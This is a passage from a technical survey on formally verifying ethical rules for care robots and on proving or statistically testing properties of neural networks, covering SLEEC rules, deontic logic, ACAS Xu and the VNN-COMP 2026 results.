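The repaired rule, R3′, keeps the four-minute limit but changes the exception. The robot must hold off only if the user is responsive and does not assent, and only for one minute. The robot must now be able to determine whether she is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it could ask "Are you okay?" and use deep learning to check for an answer. The repair improves the rule but makes it depend on another learned component.

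R3′ also has a gap. An exception replaces the original response, so the rule doesn't require a call once the minute is over. If the user refuses help and loses consciousness two minutes later, the robot could do nothing and still comply, unless its software reports a new fall. LEGOS-SLEEC could expose this gap, but only if somebody had listed it as a concern.

### Building the robot and verifying the design

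In the fourth stage, developers label training data with the distinctions in the rules, such as falls with and without assent, so that the robot can learn them. They also install guardrails, which monitor compliance with the rules at runtime. The guardrails are separate from the rest of the software, so the team can change a rule without retraining the whole robot.

This step can undo earlier repairs. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail for R3′ that blocks the emergency call unless the user assents or something more urgent applies, such as a smoke alarm. The description leaves out the condition about responsiveness, so a programmer who followed it literally would restore the fault that R3′ was meant to remove. The description also gives the smoke alarm a priority that R2 and R3′ do not contain. That priority is sensible, but it belongs in the rules, where the stakeholders and the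 checkers can see it.

In the last stage, engineers draw the robot's control logic in RoboChart, a diagram language, and a tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP. A model checker then verifies the design by checking the translation against the rules. If the design passes, other tools can generate code from the same diagram, which reduces the chance of programming mistakes.

The counterexample for the design that put errands before emergencies shows how the five-minute delay arose. After the fall, three one-minute tocks pass before the robot abandons its errand. Two more pass before it checks whether the user assents. She does, and the robot then calls. Either delay alone would have been within the four-minute limit, so testing the errand and the response to a fall separately could easily have missed the problem. The design would also violate the repaired R3′, because the user assented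 and so the four-minute limit still applied.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

A proof about a design leaves open whether the finished robot follows the rules when it runs. To enforce SLEEC rules at run time, software needs an exact meaning for "unless", which is less obvious than it looks. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue from ordinary English that "A unless B" means only "if not B, then A". It leaves open what happens when B is true. The longer phrase "A unless B, in which case C" fills that gap:

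(¬B → A) ∧ (B → C)

Their example is the rule about opening the curtains for a user who may be undressed. Let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. Let o be a duty to open the curtains, n a duty to keep them closed and s a duty to explain why. The rule becomes

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Standard reasoning software can derive the robot's duties from this formula and the robot's sensor data. The formula does not represent time, so a translation of this kind would not by itself reveal the timing conflict between R2 and R3.

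In the formula, each exception also applies only if the previous one does, so the robot considers distress only when the user is undressed. This makes no difference to the curtains, since the robot opens them for a dressed user anyway, but it matters in the system that De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) present in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*.

The SLEEC@run.time software overrides a robot's plans when a rule requires something else. It reads the robot's sensors, translates the readings into conditions such as "the user is asleep", runs a formal model of the rules to find which duties apply, and sends those duties to the robot as tasks. The example is a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and meals. The robot has nine rules, which the developers can replace while it is running.

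The team tested the software on 750 cases with random combinations of conditions, and in every case it enforced exactly the duties the rules required. It added an average of 76.1 milliseconds to the robot's response time, and never more than 104. More than half of that average was processing time in the component that works out which duties to enforce, although running the formal model took less than 2 milliseconds. In further tests with artificial rulesets, the time to run the model grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The model took about 15 milliseconds for rulesets around the size of the largest published one the team considered, which has 39 rules for a self-driving car, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

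The tests behind the perfect score could reveal a programming error but not a bad rule, because the correct answers came from the same reading of the rules as the software. Under one mealtime rule, for example, the robot reminds a patient to eat if she isn't ready. If she is asleep, it wakes her gently. If she is in the dreaming stage of sleep, it leaves her alone and informs a nurse. If she is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts the nurse. Because each exception depends on the one before, the hypoglycaemia alert applies only to a patient who is asleep and dreaming, while a patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat.

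The robot's ordinary health monitoring might still alert someone in that case, but the ethical rule does not require it. In Calinescu and colleagues' language, one true exception is enough to replace the original response, and if several are true, the outermost determines the response. Under that reading, the same sentence would bring the nurse. Reviewers of SLEEC rules therefore need to know which reading the tool uses as well as the wording of the rules.

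De Sanctis and colleagues noticed a similar effect in an exercise rule, where the robot considers physical problems only after it has encouraged a patient who did too few repetitions. They defend this order as avoiding needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's normal software. This division is reasonable if someone also verifies that software.

Four experts reviewed the rules. All had published research on SLEEC rules and worked in areas related to computer science, so the review didn't include patients or nurses. The experts suggested useful changes but disagreed about the rule that stops the robot from sharing medical data without consent. Two thought it protected autonomy, while a third considered it a legal requirement, and the team adopted the third expert's view. The robot behaves the same either way, but the disagreement matters if someone later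 cites the rule as evidence that the system respects autonomy.

The 750 test cases also used simulated conditions. They ran on a small wheeled robot, but the team replaced its perception with prepared values, partly to keep its sensors from influencing the results. A separate demonstration implemented one rule on a humanoid robot called ARI. That prototype does not yet enforce time limits, so it could not enforce a rule such as R2.

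### Ranking plans by the principles they break

SLEEC rules require people to foresee each exception. Another approach is to rank the principles and let the system compare its options when a problem arises. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent that does this and verified how it chooses. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the resulting system, Ethan. Ethan's designers assumed that testing or verification had already ensured that its normal behaviour was ethical. The ranking is for exceptional situations, where Ethan may have to use planning or learning software that is difficult to verify.

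*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with an ethical policy that puts principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" in a strict order. Other components label each plan with the principles it would break, and the agent picks the plan that is least bad according to the policy.

Suppose a care robot is carrying a bowl of sauce when its user stumbles. It can drop the bowl on the carpet and steady her, or put the bowl down first and reach her too late. The robot drops the bowl because its principles rank preventing harm to a person above avoiding property damage, so it doesn't need a specific rule about bowls.

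A model checker can prove that the agent always follows its policy, so the agent chooses a plan that breaks a principle only when every alternative is worse. But the agent chooses "to the best of its beliefs", as Dennis and colleagues put it, and the proof does not show that those beliefs are correct. If the labelling component overlooks the danger to the user, the second plan appears to break no principle, and the robot puts the bowl down carefully while she falls. The proof still holds because the robot followed its policy.

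The method does have the advantage of separating what engineers can verify from what they can't. The proof about the final choice holds no matter how opaque the planner's technique is. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) continues this line of work with published code for three verified systems: a smart home, a robot that sees a person approaching a hazard, and an unmanned aircraft.

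### A logic of obligation over time

The designs so far deal with a system's individual actions. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya T.V. and Rao, 2025) specifies properties of a system as a whole. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, in which Oφ means "φ is obligatory". Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory (Fφ = O¬φ) and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory (Pφ = ¬O¬φ). Temporal logic adds "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until". In the combined logic, □O¬g could mean that the system is always obliged not to base its decisions on gender.

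The formulas get their meaning from a set of possible worlds. At each moment, some worlds are acceptable according to the norms, and Oφ is true if φ holds in all the acceptable worlds. The logic requires at least one acceptable world at every moment. A duty to call an ambulance now and a duty not to call one now would leave no acceptable world, so a ruleset that implies both is contradictory. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover that started from conflicting duties could prove that the system is fair even if it isn't. Engineers who use this logic have to find conflicts like the one between R2 and R3 before they can trust a proof.

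Priya T.V. and Rao applied the logic to COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and to a system that predicts loan approvals. They wrote down properties that each system should have, then used an automated theorem prover to check these against facts taken from real data and the systems' predictions. Both systems failed some of the properties on fairness and non-discrimination and satisfied others. The method also produces counterexamples, which are more useful to a developer than a pass-or-fail result alone.

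How much passing verification would show depends on how the property is worded. For example, one property might say that a system with gender among its inputs should avoid decisions explicitly based on it. A lender could satisfy this by ignoring the gender field and still disadvantage women through a related input, such as years of part-time work. The result also depends on which of several competing definitions of fairness the engineer chooses. Because the facts used in a proof come from particular data, a proof based on data about defendants, for example, applies to next year's defendants only if they are similar to those in the data.

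Other researchers use deontic logic earlier in development. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a version for agents that learn by trial and error. Designers can use it to find conflicts between what an agent does and what it ought to do, then modify the agent's policy to remove those conflicts. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) deals with research that uses people's financial data to study mental health. Its rules come from an ethics review, a data protection impact assessment, the research literature and the EU AI Act, so each formula has a documented source that an auditor can check. The framework covers data collection and modelling but not deployment, so its rules do not cover the use of the model to make decisions about patients.

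### Formal Raising and its priorities

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using ranked properties throughout a model's development. They build on model raising, the idea that a language model should learn values alongside its other abilities from the start of training rather than through later correction. Formal Raising adds explicit properties that a program can check, so developers can inspect what the model is supposed to learn.

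Each property has a priority and may also be marked as hard. To compare two actions, the program counts how many properties each would violate at the highest priority, then at each lower priority until the counts differ. It ranks the action with fewer violations at that priority higher. But an action that violates a hard property always ranks below one that does not.

The main example is an attacker who asks where someone is. Protection of life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50. Telling the truth violates protection of life, and lying violates truthfulness. The two actions already differ at priority 100, so the program recommends lying. It still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness, and the rules need no explicit exception for lying to save a life.

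If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports a tie, and a person can then choose between them or add a property. Reporting the tie is more transparent than choosing arbitrarily, and Drechsler and Plump suggest using such cases as further training material.

The ranking would also settle the conflict between R2 and R3, because protection of life ranks above autonomy, which has priority 70. The robot would call about the fire at once. But it would also call after any fall its software labelled dangerous, whatever the user wanted, so she would lose the time R3 gave her to refuse. Because the priorities only set an order, no number of lower violations can outweigh a higher one. The robot would choose an action that involves lying, manipulation and a breach of privacy over one whose only fault is a danger to life, even if that danger is barely large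 enough to count. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a strict order may be too rigid and mention thresholds and context-dependent priorities as possible improvements.

They also want properties that cover sequences of events, and one of their formulas shows how easily a translation can go wrong. They borrow from PSL, a language for specifying computer chips, to require assistance within two steps of a threat to life. But their formula uses the operator next_a, which requires the condition to hold at every step in the range, instead of next_e, which requires it to hold in at least one. A system that finished helping at the first step would violate the formula, even though it met the intended requirement.

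The implemented part of Formal Raising is a short C program that compares actions whose violations someone has already labelled. Drechsler and Plump outline how its results could be used to select training data or reward a model, but they have not trained a model this way. They consider it unrealistic to verify a large language model's internals with current techniques, and would instead verify interfaces, tool calls and critical decisions.

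### Good rules and correct labels

All these guarantees have the same two conditions. The rules have to be the right ones, and the system has to describe its situation correctly in the terms the rules use. If it does not, each design can work exactly as proved and still do harm:

| Design | What holds | A mistake outside the guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLEEC rules (Calinescu and colleagues) | The control design obeys R3′ | The robot takes an unconscious user for a responsive one | No call for a minute, and no duty to call later |
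| Runtime enforcement (De Sanctis and colleagues) | The robot receives the duties its rules imply | It takes a stranger for an authorised doctor | It shares medical data |
| Ranked plans (Dennis and colleagues) | The agent picks the least bad plan | The labelling component misses a danger | The dangerous plan wins |
| Deontic temporal logic (Priya T.V. and Rao) | A fairness property follows from recorded facts | Nobody records that an input stands in for gender | A discriminatory system passes |
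| Formal Raising (Drechsler and Plump) | The choice follows the priorities | The system takes a worried daughter for an attacker | It lies to her |

Engineers can estimate how much the labels matter. Suppose ALMI detects 98 of every 100 falls and recognises 95 of every 100 unconscious users as unresponsive (both figures are invented). If the two kinds of error are independent, the robot correctly handles 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of falls by unconscious users. In the other 7%, it does not make the call that R3′ requires, even though its control design is proved correct. Engineers could lower that 7% with a better detector but not with a stronger proof about the control design.

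Some concepts are also much harder to label than others. Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor readings into true-or-false statements, and that engineers can usually implement only one interpretation of an abstract term. A threshold may be enough for smoke, but people disagree about clear examples of manipulation, distress or assent, so nobody can produce correct labels to measure the system against. Calinescu and colleagues add that a person's consent may last for days while a robot's sensors update many times a second, so designers have to decide how often to ask again.

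Missing rules are a related problem. Charisi and colleagues cite a thought experiment about an agent that is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. A person doesn't need a rule to decide this, but a machine has only the background knowledge it has been given. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and say the field still needs criteria for deciding when a ruleset is sufficient.

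Researchers know about these limits and have several replies. Drechsler and Plump compare their method with chip verification, where a proof also applies only to the model and its assumptions. The comparison is logically correct but understates the problem. Chip designers know what a 1 on a wire means because they built the wire that the property refers to, but nobody designed the conversations in which a system has to recognise manipulation.

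Their other, stronger reply is that people disagree about ethics whether or not anyone writes the disagreement down, and an explicit list of priorities lets them see what they disagree about. Two hospitals could run the same program with different priorities for privacy, and a patient could compare them. Priya T.V. and Rao claim more modestly that formal methods should support moral deliberation, not replace it. The faults in R3 are good evidence for both views. People wrote a rule that sounded respectful, used a tool to find that the rule would abandon an unconscious user, and then had to decide what to change.

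De Sanctis and colleagues accept that an incomplete ruleset could let their robot behave unethically without triggering any rule. They propose to repeat the elicitation and keep consulting experts, and they built the software so that new rules can replace old ones without changes to the rest of the robot. This helps once somebody has noticed a problem. To notice one, a care provider would also have to record incidents in which the robot followed its rules but people were unhappy with the result.

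Calinescu and colleagues go furthest, because they treat cancelling the project as a legitimate result. They say a team should stop if the stakeholders can't agree on the rules, if the robot needs a capability that is impossible or too expensive to build, or if removing the objectionable capabilities leaves it useless. They count stopping as a success because it keeps a harmful robot out of people's homes and may reveal a gap in regulation or technology.

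The option to cancel the project makes the process stronger than a checklist that always ends in a product, but a team can cancel only because of a problem it has found. The five stages include formal checks of the rules and the control design, but they set no required accuracy for the components that detect a fall or a response. The paper suggests detailed simulations of the robot and its surroundings as a partial remedy, and says that linking these formally to the rules needs more research. In the meantime, a team could set its own requirement, such as that the responsiveness check must recognise 99 of 100 unconscious people in staged trials, and agree before the trials to cancel the project if the check falls short.

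## Reliability: proving properties of a neural network

Reliability serves the ethical principle of preventing harm, and a care robot's reliability depends heavily on its fall detector. Engineers can prove mathematical statements about how the detector's output depends on its input, even though they have no written definition of a fall to check the detector against.

Suppose the detector gives each picture x a score f_k(x) for every possible answer k, such as "fall" or "no fall", and reports the answer with the highest score. If its answer for x is c, the condition for local robustness becomes

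f_c(x′) > f_k(x′) for every k ≠ c and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single input, so the condition covers every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. If ε is 2/255, each pixel can be up to two steps brighter or darker on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Local robustness is a special case of an input-output property, which has the form

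for every x ∈ X, f(x) ∈ Y

X is the set of inputs that the engineer wants to cover, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For local robustness, X is the box of pictures around x, and Y is the set of outputs in which c has the highest score. A verification tool looks for either a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y) or a proof that none exists.

A proof of local robustness around 500 pictures of falls would cover only a small part of preventing harm. It would show that the detector would still detect those 500 falls if the brightness changed slightly, but not how many other falls it misses.

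### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. They might be readings from two light sensors in the same room. The network has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

Bound propagation works out the range of values each part of the network can take, one layer at a time. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does h₂. Their sum is at most 2, which is more than 1.5, so this doesn't prove the property. It doesn't refute it either, because no input produces 2. Both h₁ and h₂ would have to equal 1, but h₁ is positive only when x₁ is larger and h₂ only when x₂ is larger, and the separate ranges don't include this connection.

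Splitting the problem into two cases proves the property. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1. So y is at most 1 in both cases, which together cover every input.

In branch and bound, a verification tool calculates bounds, and if they are too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem and recalculates them for each part. It can stop working on a part once the bounds prove the property there, and it can stop altogether if it finds a counterexample.

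A tool can also split the range of an input. If x₁ is at most 0.5, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. If x₁ is at least 0.5, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y is again at most 1.5. This bound is just enough to prove the property, but it would not prove that y never exceeds 1.4.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. It follows that

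y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out because the straight lines, unlike the ranges, bound each number in terms of the inputs. Linear bound propagation applies this idea to whole networks.

### Why the cases multiply

Each ReLU unit is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it returns zero. A network with n such units can therefore have up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. With 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

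The number of cases can grow quickly with the size of the network. Suppose a larger network adds the outputs of 20 copies of the small one, each with its own two inputs, and the property to prove is that the total never exceeds 30. Simple ranges allow up to 2 for each copy, or 40 in all, and splitting a copy into its two cases lowers its bound from 2 to 1. The tool has to split ten copies to bring the total down to 30, and each split doubles the number of cases, so it must check 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With 100 copies and a limit of 150, it would have to check 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. Linear bounds prove both properties without splitting because they limit each copy to 1 from the start.

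Here an engineer could also check the copies separately. That doesn't work in most real networks, because later layers mix the results of earlier ones.

Many units need no splitting because they stay on or off for every input under consideration. If x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.4, then x₁ − x₂ is always positive, h₁ is always on and h₂ is always off. Local robustness is usually easier to prove for a small ε because a larger box leaves more units undecided, which increases the number of possible cases.

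No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification as an alternative, points out that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-complete, which puts it among many problems with no known algorithm that is fast on every example. Individual examples can still be easy, as the 100 copies are with linear bounds.

### ACAS Xu

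The best-known test of these methods comes from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers wanted neural networks for this kind of system because certified avionics hardware has little storage, and a network can compress the system's data considerably while still performing well on safety (Julian, 2019, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

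The research version has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network takes as input five numbers that describe the encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five turn advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a tool called Reluplex and applied it to these networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes it as the first SMT solver designed for deep neural networks. An SMT solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Here the conditions describe the network and a violation of the property, so the property holds if the solver shows that no values satisfy them all.

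*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* also credits Reluplex with proving ten properties of the networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) use the same properties in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, checking four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 tasks. However, the network violates the property in 47 of these tasks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

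A violation means that the network gives a forbidden answer for some encounter, which may not lead to a collision. Proving the property doesn't rule out a collision either, since the outcome also depends on how the aircraft respond to the advice. Julian therefore uses verification tools to bound the network's outputs, then a reachability analysis to work out every way an encounter could develop if the aircraft follow the advice. Networks inspired by the ACAS X family passed this stronger test as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed limits. When Julian relaxed the limits, potentially unsafe encounters appeared.

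Those limits belong in E, the description of the environment in Wing's formula E, M ⊨ P. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses ACAS Xu as an example and asks developers to show that their formal model is valid for both the network and its environment. A reviewer of Julian's proof would need flight data showing that real aircraft stay within the limits.

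Ten properties also leave most of the network's behaviour unverified. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that nobody has used formal verification to show full policy agreement, in which a network gives the advice its designers intended at every point of a complete grid of inputs. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give poor advice in an encounter that none of them covers.

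### The 2026 competition

The yearly VNN-COMP competition tests the tools more broadly. Its organisers run every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost. In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the regular track had 3,373 tasks, grouped into 24 benchmarks of related tasks.

The people who propose a benchmark also set its time limits. These range from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network. An engineer preparing evidence for an aircraft could let a tool run for weeks, so a timeout in the competition doesn't mean that a property can't be proved.

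As in 2025, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool needs 15 correct answers to offset one mistake. NeuralSAT, for example, solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier tasks but received 86 penalties, which left it with −3,270 points and a score of zero for that benchmark. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The maximum for the regular track was 2,400.

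| Place | Tool | Score | Tasks solved | Share of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% |

A task counts as solved if the verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, proved the property in 1,982 tasks and found a counterexample in 1,182, so the property was false in more than a third of the tasks it solved. It solved every task in the sentence-classifier benchmark, which makes up almost a third of the total. Without that benchmark, the share of tasks it solved falls to 90.9%.

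The SuperSimple entry shows how much splitting a problem into cases contributes. This deliberately basic tool searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, but it never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties, while the three best tools on that benchmark proved all 139.

The results also vary a great deal from one kind of network to another. The figures below are for α,β-CROWN, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

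| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (small colour pictures) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 of 200 |
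| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 of 18 |

VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its tasks and only 61.5% of the transformers'. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 tasks change just one pixel, which leaves few units undecided. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the tasks that simple methods could solve. (ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. Nobody found a counterexample to contradict it, but the designers warn that this benchmark is poorly suited to exposing false proofs.)

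The VGGNet16 results show that formal verification is sometimes tractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons, although *Bounding the Black Box* considers it intractable above that size. That view is closer to the truth for demanding properties of large networks. The competition also gives little reason to expect that language models can be verified, since its transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of their test pictures correctly.

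Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this makes it less accurate. One of the new benchmarks uses image classifiers trained in this way. Konstantin Kaulen, who designed the benchmark, measured each network's certified accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool can also prove local robustness. The highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, another collection of small colour pictures, was 66.04% at ε = 2/255, from a network that classified 83.54% of the unaltered pictures correctly. A network with the same basic design, trained for changes four times as large, classified 57.19% of the unaltered pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.49%. Across all six networks, 5% of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

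In a home, a more accurate image detector might prevent more harm than one with stronger proofs. The choice depends on how often the disturbance covered by the proof occurs there, which a verifier can't determine.

### Properties with an ethical purpose

The sentence classifiers in the safeNLP benchmark come closest to an ethical rule. One of the two networks recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?" and is meant to help enforce a chatbot's duty to disclose that it isn't human. The other deals with medical queries, where a chatbot could give harmful advice.

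To represent sentences as numbers, the designers used a language model to turn each sentence and several rewordings of it into points with 30 coordinates. They then drew the smallest box that contained these points. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, which should also cover rewordings nobody has thought of.

The classifiers failed this test in 662 of 1,080 cases. Some of the failures may be harmless, because a box can contain points that don't correspond to any sentence. When a classifier passes, a new rewording may still land outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, which has 128 hidden units, and not the language model that produces the points. Even a perfect classifier would only recognise the question, and another part of the chatbot would still have to answer it honestly.

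The new version of the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, could help with other principles because it can express properties that compare two runs of the same network, which the old version couldn't. An engineer could use it to state that two loan applicants who differ only in gender always receive the same decision. A tool could then check this property for every pair of applicants in a stated range, not just the pairs in a test set. The property would still miss discrimination through related inputs, as in the example of part-time work.

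### What changed since 2025

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN also won that year, solving 2,575 tasks. Its total rose to 3,164 in 2026, mostly because there were more benchmarks. VGGNet16, for instance, moved from the separate extended track to the regular one.

Benchmarks that appeared in both years allow a fairer comparison, although the organisers seem to draw new tasks for many of them. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN went from 129 solved tasks to 160 out of 200. It had already solved every task on ACAS Xu. Some lower-ranked tools improved more. In 2025, PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, solved 40 of 194 tasks about networks used in databases and video streaming. A year later it solved 163.

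The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, is new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It finished within 3% of the winner's score and received no penalties in the regular track. This suggests that good verification tools are becoming easier to build. They still need checking, and the organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can confirm.

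### EASA's study with Collins Aerospace

Aviation already accepts formal proofs about ordinary software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) traces this to the 2010s, when the airborne software standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 opened certification to formal methods. The standard emphasises soundness. Industrial experience suggests the methods must also be automated, because engineers have to repeat the checks on large programs without writing each proof by hand.

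EASA and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace investigated whether formal methods could work for machine learning, and published their report, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), in April 2023. According to EASA, it addresses the concept paper's objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data don't produce a very different model. The trained model's stability concerns changes to the input, so proofs of local robustness can help establish it.

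The industrial example in Cofer (2023), a set of slides on the project, is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft part. Maintenance crews could use the estimate to replace a bearing before it fails and to leave a sound one in place. An overestimate could put people at risk, and an underestimate wastes money.

Collins also contributed three networks of this kind to VNN-COMP, and their properties show what an engineer can ask for when the inputs are physical measurements:

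- Robustness: the estimate stays within set limits when between 2 and 16 of the sensor readings change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: when a reading shifts in a direction that indicates more wear, the estimate does not rise.
- If-then rules: when the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

Monotonicity is especially useful because it expresses something engineers know about wear, whereas specifying robustness only requires choosing a number for ε. In 2026 seven tools solved all 62 Collins tasks, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. The tools are therefore fast enough for networks of this size (60,000 to 262,000 parameters). Because of the counterexamples, Collins's engineers must either improve the networks or argue that a 40% error in 16 readings at once is too unlikely to matter.

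*The research objectives and expected outcome*, an EASA page about a later project, says ForMuLA identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. Both partners had reasons to be optimistic, since the goals listed in Cofer's slides included EASA validating formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" and Collins becoming a technical leader in the field. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published eleven months after the study, was more cautious and treated the methods as limited to local evaluations.

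The later project, MLEAP, tests methods on drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, transcription of air traffic control conversations, and aircraft inspection from pictures. Formal methods suit collision avoidance best. For transcription, an engineer could prove that a little added noise leaves the text unchanged, but couldn't write down the set Y of correct transcripts for speech that nobody has heard yet.

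### What 3,000 successful tests establish

Tests can provide a different kind of guarantee, a limit on how often a system fails. Suppose a fall detector has an unknown failure rate p, and engineers test it on n falls that they have chosen independently and at random. The probability that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

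(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 tests and no failures, the upper limit on the detector's failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, the detector would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

It is easy to run tests that are not independent. If engineers stage 30 falls and take 100 pictures of each, they have 3,000 pictures but only 30 independent falls. Zero failures would then establish an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate. The result also applies only to the distribution the tests came from, the D in Wing's formula. A detector that passed 3,000 tests in daylight could miss every fall at night. If the developers retrain the detector, it becomes a new M and they need to test it again with new tests.

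A detector can also meet a limit on its average failure rate while always failing in a small region of inputs. If that region contains one in a million of the inputs the detector normally receives, 3,000 random tests have a 99.7% chance of missing it. Such a region may be acceptable when inputs arrive by chance, but not when an attacker can choose them.

### Choosing between proof and statistics

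Proof is the better choice when engineers can define both the dangerous inputs and the acceptable outputs, and when even a rare failure would be catastrophic. ACAS Xu meets these conditions. It has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, and testing alone can't show that it stays within aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours.

Statistical evidence is better when nobody can write down the property but people can label examples of it, as with pictures of falls. Tests also measure how many falls the detector will miss in homes like the ones in the trial, which is what a care provider most wants to know. They work even when the supplier won't reveal the product's internals. *Bounding the Black Box* makes this point against SMT-based verification, which needs full access to a network's structure and weights. This is a stronger objection than the one about size.

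Some tools offer both proofs and statistical guarantees. NNV can prove exact or conservative bounds on a network's output. For large networks, it also offers conformal prediction, which uses sampled outputs to set a range that holds with a stated probability. An engineer who cites a result from NNV should therefore state which method produced it.

Engineers can also apply the statistical formula to proofs. Suppose the detector recognises all 3,000 pictures of falls drawn at random from trial homes, and a verifier proves local robustness around each. Engineers can then be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of falls in such homes would produce a picture that the detector misses or might miss after a change smaller than ε. Combining statistics and proofs covers more of what prevention of harm requires than either does alone.

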